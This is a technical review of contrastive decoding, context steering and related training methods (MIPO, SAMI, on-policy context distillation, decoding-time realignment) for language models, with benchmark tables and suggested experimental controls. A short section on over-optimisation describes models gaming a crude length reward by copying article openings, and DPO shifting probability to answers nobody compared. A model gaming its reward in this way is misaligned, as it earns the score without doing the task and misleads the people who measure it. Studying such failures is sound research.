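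| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models. Compared with using the constraint alone, adding VCD made the results worse for all three models, by 3.8 to 5.3 points. Adding SID made them worse for two models and slightly better for LLaVA. With 500 photos, the margin of error on each percentage is about 4 points, so the consistent order across models is more convincing than any single difference.

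Removing unlikely tokens at the usual threshold of 0.1 reduced errors in these longer answers, but most of their wording still differed from the greedy answers. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers to the same question by dividing the number of distinct tokens they share by the number that appear in either. For LLaVA, overlap with the greedy answer was 0.34 under ordinary sampling and 0.41 with a threshold of 0.1. It reached 0.97 only with a threshold of 1, which leaves almost nothing but the top token.

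In another test, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers of the same mean and spread. With noise matched to the VCD contrast, LLaVA invented an object in 51.4% of captions, compared with 57.2% with VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the rate was 51.5%, almost the same as SID's 51.8%. The random numbers were fairly small, so this test is close to the one with the constraint alone, but it confirms that the real contrast was no better than noise at preventing invented objects in this test.

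The paper also reports that the contrast raised the scores of invented objects more often than it lowered them. But the researchers subtracted raw logits, whose difference includes a constant, so a positive value doesn't mean a token became more likely.

Their test on POPE avoids this problem because it uses the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no", which cancels the constant. They asked LLaVA 9,000 questions and looked at the cases where it answered "yes". A useful contrast would lower the log-odds of "yes" when the object was absent. VCD raised them by an average of 3.3 when the object was absent and 3.6 when it was present. SID distinguished the two cases better, with increases of 1.6 and 3.1, but it still made the wrong answers more likely.

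The researchers then gave "yes" the same bonus on every question. Greedy decoding was right 85.5% of the time, and the contrast methods scored between 85.0% and 85.9%. The best fixed bonus reached 86.9%, though this is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the bonus on the same questions. Replacing VCD's varying adjustment with its average required no such search, and it raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%. The part of the adjustment that depended on the photo therefore made the answers worse.

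### How far this applies to prompts

The problem with sampling affects text as much as images. Any method that sharpens the distribution or removes unlikely tokens can beat ordinary sampling, whichever contexts it contrasts. Comparisons that use greedy decoding for both the method and the baseline, such as those of Dong and colleagues, don't have this weakness.

In text, a contrast can also shift the model towards one answer, making refusals or "unknown" more likely on every request. A fixed bonus for that answer is a good control here.

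The finding that the contrast carries no useful information is less general. A noisy photo is an indirect way to detect objects that a model has imagined, whereas a toddler description directly changes the words the model should use. A fixed bonus for a single word would not turn a physics lesson into a story about a toy car. Context contrast can almost certainly change style. The image studies give more reason to doubt claims that it makes answers more accurate, since nobody has shown that the contrast favours true answers.

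ICD is the closest of the three methods to a prompt contrast, since it changes only the instruction. On POPE, it adjusted the log-odds by only about 0.2 on average, while a typical lead for "yes" was about 3.2. But its misleading instruction was meant to make the model less certain about the photo, so we can learn little from this result about a well-matched pair of personas.

Contrast can also beat greedy decoding. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compared several methods with a greedy baseline on questions about sound recordings. With one method that manipulates the audio input, Qwen2.5-Omni's average rose from 69.6% to 82.7% on one benchmark and from 45.1% to 54.3% on another. Sharpening can't explain gains over greedy decoding, but a preference for certain answers could. The benefit depended heavily on the model. The same method raised DeSTA2.5-Audio's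 average by only 1.1 points on the first benchmark, and it lowered Audio Flamingo 3's average from 75.0% to 73.9% on a third.

### A set of controls

These studies suggest a standard set of comparisons. Each control uses the same model, requests and length limit as the steered run.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting with the same sampling settings | whether steering changes anything |
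| Greedy decoding without contrast | whether less randomness is enough |
| Temperature of 1/(1 + α) without contrast | whether sharpening is enough |
| The plausibility constraint with α = 0 | whether removing unlikely tokens is enough |
| An unrelated contrast context | whether the content of the contrast matters |
| A fixed bonus for one answer, such as refusing | whether a general preference for that answer is enough |
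| A better-written steering prompt | whether steering is necessary |
| Two sampled answers, with a rule for choosing one | whether the second run could be put to better use |

The easiest first test is to compare greedy decoding with and without the contrast, because it needs only one answer per request in each condition. If steering doesn't help there, a gain under sampling probably comes from sharpening or from the constraint. If it does help, comparisons with the unrelated context and the fixed bonus can show whether the meaning of the contrast caused the gain.

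Even if the contrast caused an improvement, a few extra words in the prompt might have produced it too. The last two controls test for this. In Dong and colleagues' tests, rewording alone changed Qwen-2.5-7B's formatting accuracy by 7 points, so the baseline prompt deserves as much effort as the contrast. It is best to settle the baseline's wording on separate requests before running the comparison.

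Generating two ordinary answers takes about as much computation as generating one steered answer. If an ordinary answer passes a formatting check 60% of the time, at least one of two independent answers would pass 84% of the time, or less often if some requests are much harder than others. A program can pick the answer that passes. For a persona, the software could rank the two answers by their total context contrast, or use a judge that plays no part in the final scoring. The choice must not use information that is unavailable in practice, such as the correct answer to a maths problem.

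The results should also show how many answers steering fixed and how many it broke. Yin and colleagues recommend this because a method can correct many errors while spoiling answers that were already right. Suppose steering fixes 40 answers and breaks 20, while another method fixes 130 and breaks 110. Both gain 20 answers, but the first result is much less likely to be chance. McNemar's test makes this comparison by using only the answers that changed:

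χ² = (|fixed − broken| − 1)² / (fixed + broken)

The first method gets 6.0 (p ≈ 0.01) and the second gets 1.5 (p ≈ 0.22). The second method also disrupts far more answers for the same net gain.

### Plotting every strength

Testing at only one α can make almost any method look good or bad. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys tested nine strengths from 0 to 4 on LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model. They subtracted the model's prediction without the prompt, and their guidance weight is the same as α. The table shows five of the strengths on three tasks, with perplexity from separate runs.

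| Task | Measure | α = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include three given words | success | 69% | 86% | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| | perplexity | 43 | 32 | 37 | 45 | 124 |
| Meet a length requirement | success | 33% | 88% | 79% | 81% | 57% |
| | perplexity | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 1,364 |
| Meet several requirements | success | 60% | 80% | 84% | 87% | 79% |
| | perplexity | 75 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 130 |

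On the last task, strengths of 0.5 and 4 have almost the same success rate, but perplexity is nearly four times as high at 4. A strength of 2 gives the highest success rate in the table, and 0.5 gives the most fluent text. On all three tasks, text was more fluent with mild guidance than with none, so fluency doesn't always start to fall as soon as α rises above zero.

A useful plot for a steering experiment has the strength of the intended behaviour on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each α and a line joining the points in order of α. The controls go on the same plot. If a better-written prompt lies above and to the right of a steered point, it produces more of the behaviour with fewer errors, so there is no reason to use that α. For a chatbot with a restricted subject, the acceptance rate on legitimate requests could replace accuracy.

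Anyone who picks the best setting should measure it again on new requests, because when several settings are about equally good, the one with the highest score is usually the one that got luckiest. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys measured a similar effect when they chose the best moment to switch guidance off for each prompt. When they scored that choice on the same samples they had used to make it, the result overstated success by 0.9 to 6.2 points, depending on the task.

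### Gains and losses within one task

An average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. The same researchers ran 200 prompts for each of 13 tasks and drew 24 answers per prompt at every strength. They counted a prompt as helped if some strength raised its success rate by more than 10 points, and as harmed if α = 4 lowered it by more than 10 points and no other strength produced a comparable gain. A few prompts fit none of the groups. Dream-7B is another diffusion language model.

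| Prompts | Helped | Succeed without guidance | Harmed | Almost never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, all tasks | 62% | 23% | 9% | 4% |
| Dream-7B, all tasks | 63% | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| LLaDA, meet a length requirement | 82.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| LLaDA, use a letter a set number of times | 27.5% | 41.5% | 12.5% | 13% |
| LLaDA, use a word a set number of times | 27.5% | 43.5% | 29% | 0% |

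On the last task, the average success rate was 84% both without guidance and at α = 4, but these averages don't show how individual prompts changed. Strong guidance harmed 29% of the prompts and must have helped enough others to make up for them.

The share of helped prompts is probably too high because it uses the same answers to choose the best strength and to measure its gain. Suppose guidance has no effect on a prompt that succeeds half of the time. With 24 answers at each strength, the best of the eight positive strengths would still, by chance, beat the unguided result by over 10 points more than half of the time. The averages show that many of the gains are real, particularly for length, but a fair count would choose the strength on half of the answers and measure the gain on the other half.

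Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys did separate their samples this way when they tested whether guidance could stop early. For each prompt, they estimated the point after which the model could finish without guidance. Switching guidance off at that point lowered a task's average success by at most 2.4 points compared with full guidance, and raised it by 4.2 points on one task. Among prompts that had such a point, the text became more fluent on 11 of the 12 tasks where they could compare fluency. On the letter-counting task, for example, perplexity fell from 89 to 23. Much of the damage to fluency therefore came after the model no longer needed guidance.

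This timing may not apply to ordinary language models, which write from left to right, whereas a masked diffusion model can fill in a word near the end of an answer at an early step. The mixture of gains and losses is more likely to apply to them. Sanchez and colleagues used ordinary models, and at α = 0.25 their small code model did better on some programming problems and worse on a smaller number.

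A tester can look for the same pattern by sampling 20 or more answers to each request with and without steering, then reading the requests with the largest losses. If those requests have something in common, such as already asking for a simple explanation, the software can leave steering off for them.

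## Training a model on the same signal

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for every token. Training instead requires extra compute only once, to change the weights so that a single run per token produces the shifted answer.

Training can either internalise a context or amplify its effect. A model that has internalised the toddler description would talk about toy cars to everyone, even without the description in its input. A model trained to amplify descriptions would still need "I am a toddler" in its input, but would adapt its answer more than it did before training.

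### MIPO: preference pairs from two contexts

Nam and colleagues use Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO, ICML 2026) to amplify the context's effect on a model's answers. MIPO creates pairs of answers for DPO without anyone judging which answer is better. The model writes the chosen answer given a description of the user, and the rejected one with that description missing or replaced by another user's. For the request "Explain random variables", it might write the chosen answer for someone with a maths PhD and the rejected one for a seventh-grader. DPO then trains the model to prefer the chosen answer when it sees the PhD description.

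These labels contain no judgment of quality, but they do contain the PMI. We can see this in four steps, using a missing description c as the example:

1. Suppose a pair consists of answers a and b, one written with c and the other without it. The odds that a is the chosen answer are p(a|c) × p(b) to p(b|c) × p(a).
2. The logarithm of these odds is PMI(a; c) − PMI(b; c).
3. DPO fits the difference between two rewards to these log-odds. With enough pairs, the reward of an answer therefore approaches its PMI with the context, plus a constant.
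4. DPO's implicit reward is β log [π(y|c) / p(y|c)], where π is the model in training and p is the frozen original. Setting this equal to the PMI plus a constant gives

π(y|c) ∝ p(y|c) × [p(y|c) / p(y)]^(1/β)

This is the whole-answer steering optimum with α = 1/β. Nam and colleagues reach the same reward through InfoNCE, a loss that trains a model to pick the matching item from a set. With one rejected answer, this loss has the same form as the DPO loss.

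In the earlier two-token example, the context makes "a x" nine times as likely and leaves "b x" unchanged. When these two answers are paired, "a x" is chosen nine times out of ten, so DPO learns a reward gap of log 9. With β = 1, training would multiply the odds of "a x" over "b x" by nine.

Nam and colleagues set β to 0.1, so full convergence would correspond to α = 10 and multiply those odds by about 3.5 billion. Their printed objective omits β, so it only describes the case β = 1. They used a very low learning rate and usually made one pass through the data, so training presumably stopped long before the optimum. The strength of a MIPO model therefore depends on when training stops as well as on β.

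Because DPO trains on complete answers, it can also favour early words such as "Imagine", which token-by-token steering misses.

### Results on personalisation

The main experiments used five chat models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and three datasets. Community Alignment and PRISM contain real people's choices between answers, from which GPT-4o inferred each person's preferences. Multifaceted Bench supplies written preferences. A larger model judged whether each answer was at least as well personalised as a reference answer, and the table shows the percentage that were, averaged over the three datasets. "Fine-tuning" means imitating only the chosen answers, and "judge reward" means reinforcement learning with scores from a frozen copy of the same model.

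| Model | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Judge reward | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.6 | 77.5 | 73.6 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3 | 45.1 | 34.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 71.4 |

The paper's main reported gains over prompting (3% to 16%, and 51% for Qwen2.5-1.5B) are relative. In percentage points, MIPO improved on prompting by 23.9 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8.9 to 12.7 with the other small models, and 2.4 with Qwen2.5-7B. The 2.4-point gain is from a single training run and equals about ten more successes among 478 test cases. On Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the table, combining the judge reward with a mutual-information reward reached 76.3%, which was higher than MIPO's score.

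The scores for the four smaller models are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers report only the best of several ways to choose rejected answers. The judges rated only how well an answer fitted the user's preferences, so a caricature or a factual error might not have lowered its score. The check on the judges is also weak, because the reported agreement with people of at least 92% counts ties as agreement. By that measure, Qwen2.5-3B agreed perfectly with people on Community Alignment because it gave nearly every answer the top score. Without ties, the two judges agreed with people in 63% to 78% of cases.

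In a test with Llama-3.3-70B on the 84 cases of Multifaceted Bench, four other judges preferred MIPO to ordinary prompting in 54% to 62% of comparisons. With so few cases, the 54% could easily be due to chance. The average overlap in wording between answers fell in all five smaller models, though hardly at all in Qwen2.5-7B, so training did not make answers more uniform.

### Maths and multiple choice

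Maths problems have no separate user description, so the context is the problem itself. The chosen answer responds to the right problem and the rejected one to a different problem. Nobody checks whether the chosen answer is correct. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, SVAMP (another set of school maths problems) and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a multiple-choice science test. The last column gives the results for reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

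| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | MIPO | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 90.4 |

The relative gains are 20% for Llama-3.2-1B and 1% to 4% for the others. MIPO beat the correctness reward on four models, but this is not strong evidence because that baseline performed poorly. It lowered Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score from 84.5% to 69.8%.

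An answer to a different problem seems unlikely to teach arithmetic. Nam and colleagues found that the trained models were more confident when they answered multiple-choice questions correctly, so part of the gain may come from sharpening. Small models may also have learned to stay on the question and finish in the required format. Fine-tuning on the same chosen answers alone lowered average accuracy in every model, so the rejected answers contributed something, but we can't tell from final-answer accuracy whether they improved the models' reasoning.

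### Which rejected answers, and whose probabilities

Nam and colleagues compared three sources of rejected answers. Some were generated without the user's description (missing context), and others with another user's description (mismatched context). Reshuffling instead reuses the chosen answer to another request, so no new text has to be generated. Averaged over the four smaller models and the three personalisation datasets, prompting scored 66.6%, reshuffling 72.6%, mismatched contexts 76.3% and missing contexts 80.1%.

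Reshuffled pairs differ in topic as well as in user, so the model can tell the answers apart without using the description. The paper argues that mismatched contexts estimate the same reward as missing ones, because a prediction without a description equals the average prediction over all descriptions. This may not hold for a chat model, which may write a generic answer when it has no description, rather than the answer of a random user. In that case, the two options train the model on slightly different rewards.

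Rejected answers also have to be plausible. On Multifaceted Bench, using random strings of letters and numbers as the rejected answers produced no clear gain over prompting in three of the four models. Pairing each chosen answer with more rejected ones helped overall. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 70.6% with one rejected answer to 81.0% with five, then fell to 78.6% with ten. More rejected answers also mean more training pairs, which may account for some of the improvement.

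Another experiment tested whether to compute the PMI with the frozen original model or with the model in training. If the model in training computes the reward, it can score better by making its answers less likely without the context, even if its answers with the context don't change. Reinforcement learning on this moving PMI averaged 36.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 47.3% for prompting. Nam and colleagues take this as support for a fixed reference, but the comparison also changed the training algorithm. A moving reference is apparently not harmful in itself, since SAMI, an older method that also computes the contrast under the model in training, averaged 66.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and was within about one point of MIPO on the other four models.

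The paper compares MIPO with prompting and with other training methods, but not with amplifying the same context contrast in the untrained model at decoding time. We therefore don't know how much of the gain would have come from running the model a second time per token, without training.

### SAMI and its follow-up

SAMI came two years earlier, in work by Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*. Its contexts are short lists of principles, such as "be concise", and their opposites. For each request, the model writes one answer under each of two lists, and the software computes the probability of both answers under both lists. This gives a two-by-two table:

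| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles 1 | should be high | should be low |
| Principles 2 | should be low | should be high |

The loss compares the entries in both directions. Each answer should be more likely under its own list of principles than under the other list, and under each list, the matching answer should be more likely than the other answer. Together, the two comparisons estimate a lower bound on the mutual information between principles and answers.

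The loss doesn't measure quality, and the researchers warn that training for too long produces "gibberish". They prevented this by training very little. Each of three rounds restarted from the original model and used answers from the previous round's model. In the main experiments, the last round had only six weight updates.

This was enough to change the behaviour of Mistral-7B, a raw language model. GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original's in 66% of comparisons on requests for help and 77% on potentially harmful requests. These figures are corrected for length, because SAMI tends to make answers longer. Llama-3-70B was trained on styles of summary, such as talking like a pirate. When it reasoned before writing, it won 68% of comparisons on styles from training and 67% on new ones. It had apparently learned to follow style instructions more closely in general, as well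 as the particular styles.

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2025), a small follow-up, trained Llama-3.1-8B on varied tasks, using answers from its chat version because the raw model's own answers gave too weak a signal. When GPT-4 judged how well answers followed the stated principles, SAMI beat DPO in 57.5% of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing the principles, all the models were about even. On GSM8K, SAMI raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 1.1 points, while fine-tuning on the step-by-step answers raised it by 3.2. We would expect these results from a reward for revealing the context, since it helps only to the extent that the context asks for something useful.

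### Internalising a context by distillation

Context distillation trains a student model, which doesn't see the context, to imitate a teacher that does. In older versions, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them, so the student is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the answers instead. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position of the student's answer, and training minimises the KL divergence from the student's prediction to the teacher's. The teacher can be a larger model or a frozen copy of the student.

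This divergence supplies a reward for each token:

log p(token | context) under the teacher − log p(token) under the student

If the student begins as a copy of the teacher, this reward is exactly the context contrast. In the toddler example, the reward for "toy" starts at +3.9 and shrinks as the student learns to use the word without the description. It reaches zero when the student's probability matches the teacher's 5%. If the student's probability rose to 10%, the reward would be −0.7.

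Distillation minimizes a KL divergence that is zero only when the student's predictions without the context equal the teacher's predictions with it, so its target is ordinary prompting (α = 0). MIPO computes its reward with the frozen model, so an answer's reward stays the same as training makes the answer more likely. At MIPO's optimum, the context therefore has a stronger effect than it does under ordinary prompting.

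Developers could train the effect of an amplified context into a model by using the steered distribution as the teacher. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) does something similar, but contrasts two models instead of two contexts. It subtracts a raw model's predictions from those of its chat version, generates text from the result, and trains other models on that text.

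Ye and colleagues used two kinds of context in their tests. For the medical and safety tasks, it was an optimised system prompt for answering exam questions or recognising harmful text. For the maths and game tasks, it was a set of notes the model had written about earlier attempts. The games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, are small puzzles described in text. The table gives accuracy or the share of games won, in percent, with teacher and student of the same size.

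| Task and model | No context | With context | Trained on teacher's answers | Trained on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
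| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The students did better than the prompted models they were supposed to match. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra training problems the students saw. Selection may also have contributed, because in the maths and game experiments the researchers saved the student every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy. The prompted model's result involved no such selection.

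The results of a later replication seem closer to what the theory predicts. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical and safety tasks with four models and newly optimised prompts, averaging the last three saved versions instead of picking the best. The original models averaged 66.2% without the context and 74.1% with it. The students averaged 72.6%, so training recovered about four fifths of the prompt's benefit. The student beat the prompted model in only one of eight cases.

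A student can still outperform its teacher without such selection. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model play the two games, write notes, internalise them and play again over several rounds. They always used the last saved version of the model and averaged ten test runs. Notes in the context stopped helping as they accumulated, but the student passed the level reached with them and kept improving in later rounds. On Frozen Lake, its answers also shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round.

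Training this way did little damage to other abilities in these experiments. On IFEval, the formatting benchmark, Ye and colleagues' students lost 0.4 to 0.6 points in the three maths and games experiments shown above, compared with 0.5 to 1.9 for students trained on the teacher's answers. When a Qwen2.5-3B student internalised a safety prompt from a 7B teacher, it kept its medical accuracy, whereas training on the teacher's answers lowered that accuracy by about 4 points.

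Training against a larger teacher can also help a small model benefit from notes it can't use directly. Putting notes written by Qwen3-8B in the context of smaller Qwen3 models could lower their accuracy, but training those models against the 8B teacher, which had the notes, raised their accuracy.

The teacher needs to stay frozen, at least for a while. When Ye and colleagues updated it together with the student, the Sokoban score was 18.8% instead of 53.9%, and training sometimes diverged.

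### When the context comes back

A student that has internalised a system prompt can become less accurate if it receives the same prompt again, for example because a developer forgot to remove it. Wang, Chen and their coauthors tested 14 combinations of model and task, and restoring the prompt clearly reduced accuracy in 8 of them. Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it. The prompt turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

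The training loss constrains only the student's predictions without the context, so its predictions with the context can drift. Those predictions may also look oversteered. If the weights and the prompt each contribute the same shift, the predictions would be close to those at α = 1 instead of α = 0.

When a model samples its answers, some correct answers would turn wrong on a second attempt anyway, so the share that turned wrong overstates the context's effect. On maths, Qwen3-1.7B had almost the same accuracy with and without the context, yet 15.9% of its correct answers turned wrong. The medical and safety results used greedy decoding, so they don't have this weakness.

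Wang, Chen and their coauthors propose a remedy called No-Context Anchoring, which adds a penalty during training. The penalty is the KL divergence from the student's prediction without the context to its prediction with the context, and the prediction without the context is treated as fixed. This takes one more forward pass per training step. The method reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction over all 14 was 7.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with the medical prompt rose to 75.3%.

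The remedy hurts performance if the context is still useful. A 1.7B student that learned Frozen Lake from a 4B teacher won 73.4% of games without the context and 86.5% with it. Anchoring lowered the win rate with the context to 70.1%. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences are uncertain.

Anchoring a model to its answers without the context also removes the context contrast that contrastive decoding scales. The penalty is zero only when this contrast is zero for every token, and the strength α then has no effect. Anchoring is therefore unsuitable for developers who want to adjust the strength later.

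### Collapse

Training on the student's own answers can reinforce bad ones. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of loss with a different model as the teacher and no added context. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the raw Qwen3-1.7B as the student, 99.4% of the student's answers ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

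Before training, the student produced only a few long, repetitive answers, but the teacher's probabilities gave them the highest rewards, probably because repeated text is easy to predict. The problem did not show in the training loss, which converged normally. Excluding answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four maths competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already trained on good examples raised it to 16.4%.

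In their successful runs, Cui and colleagues found that training made the student answer correctly more often but didn't enable it to solve new problems. With one teacher, accuracy on competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original student solved 73 problems, and the trained student solved 65 of those and no others.

Collapse can also mean that a model tries fewer lines of reasoning. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, call this the dominant failure of self-distillation in mathematics, where a model given extra information acts as its own teacher. They relate it to which tokens receive the most weight, what the teacher sees, and how the teacher and its influence change during training. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that the teacher's feedback can make models that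 reason at length worse at searching for solutions. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested two such methods and attributed most of their reported gains to overfitting or to transferring existing reasoning habits.

The extra information in these methods is often the solution to the current problem. A teacher given the solution doesn't need to explore alternatives, and a student can't infer the solution to a new problem from its weights. A fixed system prompt is better suited to being internalised because it is the same for every request. The warnings about reasoning therefore apply less directly to a persona or a set of safety rules, though repetition could still occur.

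### Training or decoding

Training and decoding use the same signal but leave the user with different controls.

| | Contrastive decoding | MIPO and SAMI | On-policy context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context needed in use | yes | yes | no |
| Target | any chosen α | past ordinary prompting | ordinary prompting |
| Runs per token | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Changing the strength | immediate | another saved version or more training | more training |
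| Using a new context | immediate | often possible without training | new training |
| Typical failure | garbled text at high α | garbled or overlong answers after too much training | repetition, or errors when the context returns |
| Effect on other requests | none | possible | possible |

Distillation reduces computation in use the most because the model no longer has to process the context. But it replaces ordinary prompting, so its savings come from shorter inputs. MIPO is the closer substitute for steering. Its training run on Multifaceted Bench used about 3,600 pairs. For each pair, the model writes two answers and the frozen copy scores both, which takes about as much computation as four forward passes over an answer. Training on the two answers adds the equivalent of roughly six more, since a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one. The whole run therefore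 takes about as much computation as 36,000 forward passes. Steering needs one extra pass per answer when the two inputs are similar in length, so training would use less computation overall after about 36,000 answers, or later if the developers have to try several learning rates.

This calculation assumes that both methods work equally well, which none of these studies tested. The further-trained Llama model that outperformed steering in Mu and colleagues' tests was not trained on a contrast between contexts. A fair comparison would give both methods the same pairs of contexts and measure accuracy and unrelated abilities as well as personalisation.

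Mistakes are also easier to undo with decoding. If α is too high, the operator can lower it for the next request, whereas a badly trained model keeps its faults on every request until someone replaces it. Decoding can therefore serve as a trial before training. If a moderate α makes a few hundred answers childish or inaccurate, training on the same pair of contexts would probably build those faults into the weights.

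## Comparison with rewards learned from human preferences

Neither contrastive decoding nor training on the same signal, as in MIPO or context distillation, requires anyone to judge which answer is better. This saves a lot of work, but the signal measures only how characteristic an answer is of a context, according to the model. A reward learned from people's choices adds outside information about which answers are better.

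The contrast between two contexts and a reward learned from human preferences can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a model explains Newton's second law with the toddler description in its input, and we score three possible answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | PMI with the description | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook explanation of F = ma | −20 | −1 |
| Plain words: a heavier toy car needs a harder push | 15 | 2 |
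| Giggles, baby talk and the claim that heavier toys speed up more easily | 40 | −2 |

The third answer scores highest in the contrast because it sounds most like something written for a toddler. Human judges would prefer the second answer to the third about 98% of the time, given its four-point lead in reward. The false claim barely lowers the third answer's score in the contrast because it makes the answer less likely both with and without the description, and most of that drop cancels in the subtraction.

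A learned reward also depends on what people were asked. If the judges had been asked only which answer sounds more childish, they would probably have chosen the third one too. A reward model trained on general preferences can't take this user into account unless its input includes the description.

The same formula can use either a context contrast or a reward learned from human preferences. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) proves that any reward can be written as the log-probability of an answer under some distribution, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A language model can therefore represent human preferences, and software can add its log-probabilities to the scores of individual tokens.

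### How each signal can be over-optimised

Raising α too far produces caricature even if the contrast is exact, because text can be highly characteristic of a context without being good. The remedies are a lower α, a better pair of contexts or a separate check on quality, rather than more data.

A learned reward fails when it leaves out something people care about, or when it is wrong about answers unlike the ones people compared. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the first problem with a deliberately crude reward, given to any summary between 40 and 50 tokens long. A model could earn the full reward by copying the start of the article and stopping at the right length. As the models earned more of this reward, their summaries got worse.

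*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates the second problem with three possible answers. People prefer the first to the second, and the reference model never produces the third. DPO can end up giving the three answers probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90%, because its loss involves only the two answers that people compared and doesn't penalize putting probability on the third. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, would give the first answer all the probability, because the KL penalty rules out answers the reference model never produces.

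More human judgments can correct a learned reward. They can't correct a context contrast, which has no place for them.

### Changing the strength of preference training

Several methods combine the two approaches by learning a signal from preferences and applying it during decoding. They usually do this by contrasting a trained model with its earlier version. This is model contrast, since both models have the same prompt.

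Liu and colleagues use this to adjust the strength of training after it has finished. If π is the trained model and p the reference model, their token rule is

score = log p + λ × (log π − log p)

This is the steering formula with λ as the guidance scale. It gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1, and it extrapolates beyond the trained model at higher values. When applied to the probabilities of complete answers, the formula gives exactly the optimum that training would reach with the KL penalty divided by λ. For example, if the original penalty was 0.1, setting λ to 2 corresponds to training with a penalty of 0.05.

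Applied one token at a time, the rule is exact only at λ = 0 and λ = 1. At other values, it leaves out the same sum over continuations as context contrast does. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing the adjusted models with models retrained at different penalties. They tried λ from 0.5 to 10 on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large language model to judge the summaries for 1,000 requests. The two kinds of model performed similarly across this range, and some values above 1 gave better results than the original training. Leaving out the sum apparently did little harm on this task, although similar win rates don't mean the individual answers were alike.

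Very high values cause familiar problems. When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and a clear warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned the user but ran words together. Another test asked a model to rewrite arguments about student debt in natural prose without adding anything. The model invented content at low values, did the task well at 2, and copied the arguments word for word at 5, with stray characters between them.

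Running both models doubles the decoding time and memory. Averaging their weights avoids this but gives worse results. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains the reference model to match the mixed predictions, so decoding then takes only one run per token.

### Alignment-aware decoding

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) chooses tokens by the ratio alone. At each position, it applies the plausibility constraint to the DPO model's predictions, with the usual threshold of 0.1, and picks the remaining token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. This is the limit of the steering formula as α grows.

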